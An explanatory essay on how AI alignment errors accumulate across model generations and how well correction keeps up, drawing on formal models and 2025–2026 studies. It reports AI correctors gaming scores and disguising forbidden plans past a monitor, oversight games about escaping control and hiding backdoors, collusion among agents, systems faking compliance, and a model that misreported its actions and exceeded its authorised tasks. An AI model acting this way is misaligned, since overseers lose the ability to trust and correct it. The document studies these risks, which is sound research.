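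Checking successors before they take over may be more practical. Suppose one generation in 1,000 fails, as in Clark's example, but overseers run three independent checks on every successor, each of which misses 10% of the bad ones, and replace any successor that fails a check. The risk then falls to about one in a million per generation, or 0.05% over 500 generations instead of 39%. One more check per successor would keep the total risk the same for a lineage ten times as long, so the number of checks per successor grows only with the logarithm of the number of generations, as overhead does in the threshold theorems. As with voting, if all the checks miss some of the same failures, adding more checks can't reduce the risk below the rate of those shared misses.

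Overseers could also compare each generation with a fixed reference, such as a stored early model or a written statement of their intentions, instead of with the previous generation. This stops errors from adding up. If developers could build each successor directly from the reference, it would deviate only by its own error. With r at 0.3 and s at 0.05, the average wait would rise from about 4,000 generations to about 500 million.

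Ordinary computers can store the reference almost perfectly, but applying it is much harder. An old model or document may offer little guidance on the situations that a far more capable successor faces, and any specification error in it will last as long as the reference does. Christiano's argument already includes a reference of sorts, because each successor is supposed to consult the overseer rather than just copy its predecessor. But overseers change their minds, and the AI systems may influence those changes.

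### Eigen's error threshold

Every copy of a genome can contain new mistakes, as can every successor in a lineage of AI systems. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for natural selection to preserve a genome.

Suppose one genome, the master sequence, reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants. It has L letters, and the chance of miscopying each letter is u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. The master sequence survives only if its higher speed makes up for the copies it loses to mutation, which means

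σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or approximately L < (ln σ)/u.

If the master reproduces twice as fast as its mutants and one letter in 10,000 is miscopied, the limit on its length is about 6,900 letters. At 5,000 letters, 61% of copies are perfect and σ(1 − u)^L is 1.21, so the master survives. At 8,000 letters, only 45% are perfect, the product is 0.90, and the population eventually loses the master sequence, even though it still reproduces fastest.

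Better copying raises the limit much more than stronger selection does. Making copying ten times as accurate raises it tenfold, to about 69,000 letters, while having the master replicate ten times as fast raises it only to about 30,000, because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ.

This is a threshold for a lineage only in the weak sense that it marks the point at which selection can still preserve the information somewhere in the population. At 5,000 letters, the master makes up 21% of the population in the long run, and the rest are mutants. McCourt and colleagues compare this threshold with the one they conjecture for language models on faulty chips.

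For AI systems, the copies would be successors, and whoever decides which systems to keep would do the selecting. If a good successor must inherit 1,000 properties and each has a 0.1% chance of being lost, about 37% of successors inherit all of them. Overseers could preserve the full set if they made at least 2.7 times as many copies of each good successor as of each flawed one. Clark's lineage has only one system per generation, so there is no selection and errors accumulate whenever the error rate is above zero.

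The analogy requires overseers to recognise good successors and to decide which systems spread. If market success or skill at avoiding shutdown matters more than their judgement, selection could favour misaligned systems, and accurate copying would then preserve the wrong traits.

### A model in which people reward alignment

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study what happens when selection and alignment are in tension. They model a population of AI instances that reproduce by earning the resources for more copies. An instance can use all its output for its own reproduction, or it can give up a share k to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Each lineage has an inherited probability f of behaving this way.

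In each generation, a shock such as a fault in the model's weights or a power shortage hits all the instances of a lineage at once with probability p. People then restore some of the instances, preferring those that have helped them. The lineage may also be able to restore instances by itself. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore instances divided by people's capacity to do so.

If people can tell perfectly which instances have helped them, the lineage's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

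p log(f + a) + (1 − p) log(1 − kf).

The first term rewards alignment, because more aligned instances come back after a shock. The second term is its price in normal times. Logarithms appear because growth compounds, so a single disastrous generation can outweigh many good ones. A lineage with a = 0 and f = 0, for example, dies out at the first shock. The growth rate is highest at

f = p/k − (1 − p)a,

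or at zero if this expression is negative. Natural selection favours this share of aligned behaviour, whether or not any system intends to help people.

Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces output by 10%. Lineages that cannot restore themselves evolve to behave in an aligned way 20% of the time. When their capacity to restore themselves, a, is 0.1, that share falls to about 10%. Alignment disappears when a reaches about 0.2, even though people's capacity to restore the systems is still five times the systems' own.

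The accuracy of people's judgement has a threshold too. Lo and Zhao define this accuracy as the probability that people restore an instance that has helped them, which in the model is also the probability that they refuse to restore one that has not. Random choice gives 50%. With the same numbers and a = 0, selection favours any alignment only if accuracy exceeds about 85.5%. Below that level, too many self-directed instances are restored without making the sacrifice that helping requires.

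Common-cause failures ruin a vote among AI systems, but they sustain alignment here. Without these shocks, lineages would never need restoration and would have nothing to gain from helping. Reducing the probability of a shock from 2% to 1% reduces the largest possible aligned share from 20% to 10%. More reliable AI infrastructure could therefore weaken the incentive to help people, unless people also reward helpful systems in normal times. If those rewards make up for the output that helping uses, selection favours alignment all the time. At 90% accuracy, if helping uses 10% of an instance's output, each reward has to be worth at least 12.5% of that output.

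Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. Suppose an aligned action benefits people nine times as much as a self-directed action harms them, and AI's influence grows without limit as AI becomes more common. At least 10% of actions must then be aligned, so a has to stay below about 0.1 instead of 0.2. If benefits and harms are equal, the required share is 50%, far more than the 20% that restoration can sustain in this example. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population shrinks to zero if the share stays below the required level and AI systems can outgrow the human population without human help. AI systems that depend entirely on people for restoration cannot wipe people out, because the number of AI systems collapses as the human population shrinks.

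These thresholds can also move. A lineage may put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it with fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly stops favoring alignment. Even without this, a growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Each instance then gets less of it, so a rises. If AI systems can keep growing without people, growth alone eventually takes them across the threshold, with no change in the technology or in people's accuracy. This resembles the drift model when c shrinks from one generation to the next.

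Correction of AI systems can be too strong as well as too weak, at least when the people applying it make mistakes. Lo and Zhao examine this by letting people penalise the growth of systems they judge to be self-directed. In one example, people misjudge 10% of systems, and real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Real compliance then gives the fastest growth only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is weaker, and by faking compliance if it is stronger, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake while successful fakers never are.

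Chance can determine whether the outcome is good or bad. In one version of the model, a larger human population can restore more AI systems, which strengthens the incentive to help people, and a shrinking population weakens it. Both growth and decline therefore reinforce themselves, much like two neighbouring basins of attraction. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level needed for lasting human population growth in 52% of them.

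Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the probabilities and capacities involved are hard to estimate. Their definition of alignment covers behaviour but not goals, so it does not account for a capable system that helps people for now because it plans to stop later. Most of their results assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. When they dropped this assumption for three examples, adjustment typically took 12 to 45 human generations. In one example, the aligned share was heading for 20%, below the 33% that people needed, but averaged at least 87% throughout the first human generation after controls ended.

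## What about errors that cannot be detected in time or undone?

In the drift model, correction removes a fixed share of every deviation, whatever caused it. The threshold theorems give a similar guarantee because they assume that the machine can detect any fault likely enough to matter, and that the computation is still intact when the next round of correction begins.

Some errors escape a quantum code. If all three qubits of the bit-flip code flip, every pair still agrees and the syndrome measurement detects no error. This happens once in a million rounds if each qubit independently flips 1% of the time, and a larger code makes it rarer. Designers know in advance which errors their checks will miss, and can choose a code in which all of those errors require many faults. In an AI system, a single flaw may be enough to escape the tests, and nobody has a list of the flaws that the tests miss.

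An error in a circuit can wait for the next correction because the wrong signal stays inside the machine and harms nobody before someone reads the final answer. But an AI agent acts on the world while it works. If it publishes a secret, its overseers may find the cause within a minute and still be unable to take the secret back. An agent that copied itself to computers its overseers don't control could prevent any further correction.

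### Faults that the tests do not reach

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Jeremy Gillen uses a story about shipbuilders to explain why he expects testing and patching to stop helping too early. The builders have plenty of money, but nobody has built a ship like theirs before, and they can test it only on a lake. They have to promise a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear.

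Lake tests soon reveal leaks, drag and bad handling under certain loads. Once the builders have fixed these, the ship passes every test they can run, but it is still not strong enough for the ocean, and most of the work remains. An ocean storm strains the hull more than anything on the lake can, and by the time one hits, salt, sea life and minor collisions will have weakened the hull. Careful builders can still succeed if they estimate the greatest stress that waves could cause, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. This requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

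For AI, the lake is a laboratory where the system has little control over its situation, has learned little since training and has not thought about improving itself. The ocean is the same laboratory after the system has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects self-improvement, continued learning and much wider options to cause trouble, because they can bring out goals that had no effect before.

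His examples come from human psychology. People can have a desire they don't discover until it comes within reach. They can keep habits that please their parents or teachers, then drop those habits after examining them closely. Someone who consults an imagined mentor only when the mentor would know better will stop once they know more than the mentor. An AI system with a comparable flaw could pass its tests without any deception, because the flaw would not yet affect its behavior.

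Retraining can also hide a fault. When developers notice bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train the system against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but the developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test. If the cause remains, they have lost their evidence that something was wrong.

Suppose a system starts with 80 flaws that tests can reveal and 20 that they can't. Each round of testing finds half of the visible flaws. Developers repair three-quarters of the flaws they find and only hide the rest.

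| Rounds of testing | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 4 | 5 | 39 | 44 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 40 | 40 |

After eight rounds, the tests find almost nothing, but 40 flaws remain and the number of hidden ones has doubled. More testing of the same kind can't reduce the number of flaws below this error floor. The figures are invented, but real developers are in a similar position because they can count only the visible flaws.

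Gillen agrees that every fault caught improves the odds a little, but he considers this route to advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that view by taking several theories of how an intelligent system might work and listing, for each, the flaws that would pass every test and later change the system's goals. He admits that someone looking for flaws may think up absurd ones, though someone with the intended design in mind may also overlook real ones. The exercise doesn't measure how many such flaws real systems have, so I put much more weight on his explanation of why clean test results prove little than on his forecast.

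Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said that if developers only have to train away easily detectable problems in behaviour, he doesn't expect them to fail. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, quotes him and disagrees even about that easy case. Gillen argues that we are not in the easy case.

### Could the system report its own faults?

One commenter on Gillen's post objected that an AI system could notice and report motives its developers never intended while conditions are changing. Before the change, it can only speculate about its future flaws, and afterwards it may no longer want to help. Gillen accepted that there can be such a period, but he expects most changes to be abrupt, since when people realise they don't endorse a habit, it is usually as soon as they think about it. The imagined mentor is an exception, because a system could learn only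 gradually how much its overseer knows, and might report this along the way.

The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit they have stopped endorsing, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, having narrow doubts long before the end. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy. The overseers are like a pastor who hears about the doubts and tries to redirect them, which sometimes works. But doubts can also build up unacknowledged and end in a sudden crisis, and an AI system could move from doubt to action much faster than a human if it had better ways of changing itself.

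The chance of catching an error in time depends heavily on how long the warning period lasts. If overseers inspect a system every week and each inspection has an independent 50% chance of noticing a developing change, they will miss half of the changes that take one week to develop, but only about one in 250 of those that take eight weeks.

Other replies proposed ways to make the tests more like the ocean. Roger Dearnaley described taking the ship out for half an hour on a calm day, returning to study the readings, and gradually extending the trials. To address Gillen's worry about rusted bolts, a commenter suggested putting copies of the joints in warm seawater to produce ten years' worth of rust in a month, then testing their strength.

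This is good engineering, but it works because engineers can measure the rust and know how it weakens a bolt. Nobody has a comparable way to put a system through ten years' worth of changes to its goals in a month. Gillen says developers lack the theory needed to extrapolate from safe tests to unsafe conditions. He also doubts that gradual exposure would help with a superhuman AI researcher. If such a system discovered that it would rather not be corrigible, it would probably recognise a test and pass it. Its written reasoning might not reveal this either, because a desire that has not yet formed can't appear there, and a capable model may consider the consequences of writing a thought down before doing so.

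Dearnaley expects capable systems to do more of the correcting. Gillen answered that he was not worried about the amount of work. He agrees that some nearly aligned systems will correct themselves, but he thinks the flaws they correct were never the important ones. The important flaws, in his view, are those a system can reflect on and still see no reason to change. Dearnaley's reply is therefore strongest for mistakes that come from ignorance, which a more capable system should be better at finding, and weakest for motives the system is content with.

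Another commenter asked whether the argument assumes that the system has no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen said that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption. Many motives would produce the same good behaviour in training and testing, so good behaviour can't show which one the system has. That is true, but the number of possible motives doesn't determine how likely each one is. If 50 motives fit the evidence and are equally likely, the intended one has a 2% chance. If training makes it 100 times as likely as each of the other 49, its chance is about 67%. Neither side has measured how strongly training favours the intended motive.

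Gillen can imagine one way that using AI to work on AI would go well. The engineers or their AI systems would realise that they can't find and fix faults well enough, and would then push for a pause and for research into designs whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

### Errors that end correction

*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* argues that step-by-step correction isn't guaranteed to be possible just because getting everything right at the first attempt is too hard. Even an easily repaired fault can be fatal if nobody gets the chance to repair it.

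Some errors become permanent only if they are left alone for long enough, so faster correction helps. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each step brings a chance r of recovery and a chance b of irreversible failure, so an error ends in failure with probability b/(b + r). With b at 5%, raising r from 25% to 45% lowers that probability from one in six to one in ten.

Other errors leave no time for correction. Let q be the probability, in each period, of an error that immediately ends all correction. If this risk is constant and independent from one period to the next, the chance of getting through n periods follows the formula for a chain of uncorrected steps:

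(1 − q)^n.

Better ordinary correction can't raise the overall chance of survival above (1 − q)^n, which is the chance if the system is certain to survive all the other errors.

Suppose that in each month an AI project has a 5% chance of an ordinary serious error, which is fatal unless overseers correct it in time, and a separate chance q of an error that nobody can correct. Here is the chance that the project survives 20 years, or 240 months:

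| Ordinary errors corrected in time | q = 0.1% per month | q = 0.01% per month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | 29% |
| 99% | 70% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 78% | 96% |
| All | 79% | 98% |

Better correction helps a lot at first. But with q at 0.1%, going from 99.9% to perfect correction raises the chance of surviving the 20 years by only about one percentage point, while a tenfold reduction in q raises it by 18. A 99% chance of survival would require a q below about one in 24,000 per month, even with perfect correction of everything else.

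However, q could fall over time. If it starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% every month, the monthly risks add up to only 10%, and the chance of never having an irreversible error is about 90%. Early systems could lower q by reliably making their successors safer. If more capable systems instead had more ways to cause permanent harm, q would rise.

Independent checks can lower q too, but only if they stop the error before it takes effect.

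### When no single error matters much

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, distinguishes settings where correcting errors afterwards is enough from those where it isn't. A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable harm.

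Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than an amount on the order of

ρk√T.

Suppose a decision can cost at most £100 and k is 50. If we ignore the constant that the formula leaves out, the limit on total losses for 10,000 decisions is £500,000, or £50 per decision. For a million decisions it is £5 million, or £5 per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking because the system learns from its mistakes. But if one decision could destroy a company worth £1 billion, the limit for 10,000 decisions would be £5 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

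A standard proof establishes this kind of limit for simple learning problems, but it doesn't cover neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them if developers can train on an accurate measure of what they want. Developers then wouldn't need to anticipate every new situation. The system might behave badly for a while when conditions changed, but retraining would correct it before the losses became large. This answers Gillen's worry about the ocean only where new conditions can't cause an irreversible failure before the system is retrained.

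Low stakes don't make errors easier to see. Christiano imagines a world in which safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even there, things can steadily get worse if people can't understand what AI systems are doing. Retraining would not stop this, because the overseers would not know which decisions to penalise.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

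A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset everything.

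Training takes the form of a debate. One AI system argues for an answer, another looks for weaknesses, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Systems that play it this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
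3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could do unacceptable harm, such as getting a false research result accepted. If the agent takes n actions in a session, it will take nε bad ones on average, and the developers have to show that the agent is very unlikely to take as many as Z.

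Suppose n is 1,000, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10, so the agent takes an average of one bad action per session. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one session is about one in ten million. But the agent would have the same average if it behaved perfectly in nine sessions out of ten and took ten bad actions in the tenth. The chance of disaster would then be 10%, a million times higher.

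If we know only the average error rate, the best guarantee we can give is that the chance of at least Z bad actions is at most nε/Z. Reducing this bound to one in a million would require an ε of one in 100 million. A bounded error rate is therefore useful only together with evidence about how errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. Under this assumption, errors that the debate fails to catch could form a coordinated plan.

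The sketch also assumes that errors in different sessions don't build on each other. An agent that averaged one bad action per session and could carry its plans over would reach the ten bad actions it needs after about ten sessions. The resets should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with them, and that separate runs of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

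Undetectable faults are also a problem here. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over many debates, but training will reinforce any error the judges make consistently. A system might also avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out, and conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

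In a high-stakes setting, the claims about continued training and tolerating errors both fail, because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar scrutiny to proposed actions before the agent carries them out. They think this might control the error rate, but it would only partly solve the problem that a single error can be disastrous. They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever be low-stakes. They mainly hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, can do the alignment research that later ones will need.

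### Do rare failures add up?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that even near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. A tiny failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses, and a system that copies itself can spread one failure to many others. Over time, competition may also favour systems that perform well or persist at the expense of alignment.

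Whether errors accumulate depends on whether people correct them. Suppose people use a system ten million times a day and it fails once per million uses, or ten times a day. Without repair, 3,650 failures accumulate in a year. If overseers repair a fifth of the outstanding failures each day, the number outstanding levels off at about 50. That may be tolerable if the failures are minor, so heavy use alone doesn't make near-perfect alignment inadequate.

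Failures that spread are more dangerous, but they have a threshold in the weak sense. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes before someone stops it. If R is below one, each original failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above one, failures can multiply without limit. If a faulty system passes its fault to another every ten hours on average, overseers have to stop faulty systems within ten hours on average to keep R below one. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 show how quickly misconduct can spread through a group.

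Großmann doubts that monitoring can reliably detect harm. He cites a result showing that no general method can decide, for every sufficiently powerful system, whether an action will be harmful. This is a worst-case result, and he says that such results don't rule out success in restricted settings. He advises monitoring the effects of AI continuously and responding quickly when something goes wrong. That is also a form of correction, so his argument counts more against certifying a system once and for all than against the hope that people can keep repairing it.

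His argument is strongest for errors that nobody can undo. If each use has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible disaster, then at ten million uses a day, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is 97%. To get the yearly risk below 1%, the chance per use would have to be less than about one in 360 billion.

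## What has been measured of how fast alignment errors arise and are corrected?

Most experiments that bear on how fast alignment errors arise, or how fast they can be corrected, date from 2025 or 2026. Comparing the two rates would show whether correction can outpace error. Correction is easier to study because researchers can take a model with a known fault, treat it, and measure how much of the fault remains.

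### Repairing known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures in small open-weight models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Because the models already had these failures and nobody planted them, the test is realistic, but there is no complete list of failures to check the repairs against.

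For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, got a monitor's approval for its code, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. They shared their results but could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model is honest in 60% of test cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap. This share corresponds to c in the drift model, for a single round of correction. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics,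 general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The AI researchers made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations where an AI auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke misconduct. Optimising for only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised.

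The size of the improvement varied a lot, so there is no single rate of correction, even for one team of AI researchers with one budget. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method closed 85% of the gap for deception. In runs on sycophancy that tested parts of the set-up, the full version closed 23% to 29%.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each for the task. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the luckiest would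 score about 13 points too high. The comparison therefore shows that repeated trial and error beats a single untested idea, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the people had better judgement.

The correctors also made alignment errors. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the correctors resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

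In the experiment closest to AI models correcting their successors, a weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It had to fix all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. With only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

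This result is encouraging, but with two large qualifications. The Petri audit that produced the final score had also guided the search, so the score may overstate how well the method works. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on a common index of AI capabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about a successor that is far more capable than its corrector.

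Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also needs a benchmark for each failure, so it cannot target a failure nobody has thought to measure. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about failures that are not well characterized. They argue that if each generation of AI helps align the next, its research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

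### Overseers that fall behind

How much correction suffers when the overseer is the weaker party is the subject of Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers have to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
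- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after two debaters have argued for opposite sides.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector has to spot a hidden malicious function in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor has to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. Each model received one rating for general ability and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Comparing these ratings shows how much a gain in general ability helps each side. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which favors oversight. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards. More capable Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they did not hide them better.

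From these ratings, Engels and colleagues calculated that oversight of a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further for stronger Houdinis.

These figures already account for a ladder of overseers, in which a trusted system vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, Guards are 400 points better than Houdinis of equal general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard. By the formula of Engels and colleagues, the whole ladder then succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with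 two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. Adding steps therefore cannot make failure arbitrarily rare.

Engels and colleagues calculated how the ladder would perform but never ran it, and their Houdinis were models prompted to misbehave. Their success rates also measure stopping an opponent rather than removing a fault. But the results give a reason to expect c to depend on the gap between generations, which a developer can keep small by taking smaller steps.

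### Errors that lead to more errors

In the drift model, the rate of new errors does not depend on how many errors the system already has. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested a version of this assumption within a single task. Models had to keep a running total, adding one number from a list at each turn. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of the first group tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

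To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled how many were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with many errors. Earlier errors probably lead to more errors because language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

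Errors that cause further errors offset part of the correction. In the drift model with c at 20% and e at 0.02, the deviation settled at 0.1. If the existing deviation also causes new error equal to 10% of its size, it settles at 0.2. If it causes 20%, the deviation keeps growing.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation, or they may have ignored their earlier answers, which their reasoning did not mention. Removing old turns from the history also helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

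These are arithmetic errors, and reasoning models can still pick up bad habits from their history. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models hard mathematics problems after up to five easy ones. Using a software tool cost more than reasoning unaided, but the hard problems often required it. Some versions of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, had been further trained with either DPO or GRPO, two common methods, to use the tool when appropriate.

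| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The extra training raised tool use at first, but after five easy problems the GRPO-trained model used the tool less than the model without extra training. Accuracy went up and down between rounds, so the fall in tool use is the clearer result.

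Han and colleagues also let eight agents decide in each round whether to collude. Successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed ones by 0.8, and the others kept what they had, so colluding paid on average if the chance of success was above one half. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The rates then rose over three rounds as agents saw that collusion paid. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The same learning process could therefore spread or correct the error, depending on what the environment rewarded.

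Training held up better in a third test, where agents bargained over a number and each had instructions to push it up or down. Agents trained with DPO kept following their instructions over six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly broke theirs.

Han and colleagues call this "self-evolution", but the models' weights never changed. The agents only saw a growing record of earlier rounds, so deleting it would presumably undo the drift. The results measure errors per round of experience and can't be used as a measure of errors per generation.

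### What one model passes on to the next

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so the older models could pass on errors along with abilities. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to the error. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open-weight model.

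Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when teacher and student came from different base models, the versions before specialised training. Their theoretical explanation is that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's have moved.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit with an ability instead of a preference. A teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions, and student models trained on its answers. In the more successful of two versions, this training raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from a different family scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student's 9.3%.

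The successful student acquired about 46% of the teacher's advantage. If an alignment error were copied at that rate and nothing reinforced it, only about 2% of it would remain after five generations. An error that each round of training also rewards would not fade this way.

A shared base model now looks less essential than it did. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teachers a preference for one animal and trained many students on their numbers. They then counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. Most of their comparisons used variants of a model called Pythia:

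| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The preference still transfers, but usually much more weakly. This need not contradict the earlier results, since a gain of one or two points is easy to miss when comparing a few models. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it does not depend on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute and that the earlier paper's title gives as the cause.

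Testing a teacher model does not fully predict what its students will learn from it. Tang and colleagues also trained teachers on documents written to instill a preference. When the key statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias. Two models with the same measured alignment error could therefore pass it on at different rates.

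This also matters for correction, because a corrector that writes training data could introduce its own flaws while removing others. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their main experiment by banning training data that came from the AI researchers. A less careful developer might filter the data for visible signs of misconduct and miss flaws passed on through the numbers.

### What successive releases reveal

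The tests that companies run on each new model might show how fast new errors arise. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports an improvement in that the model was less likely to stop before a task was complete.

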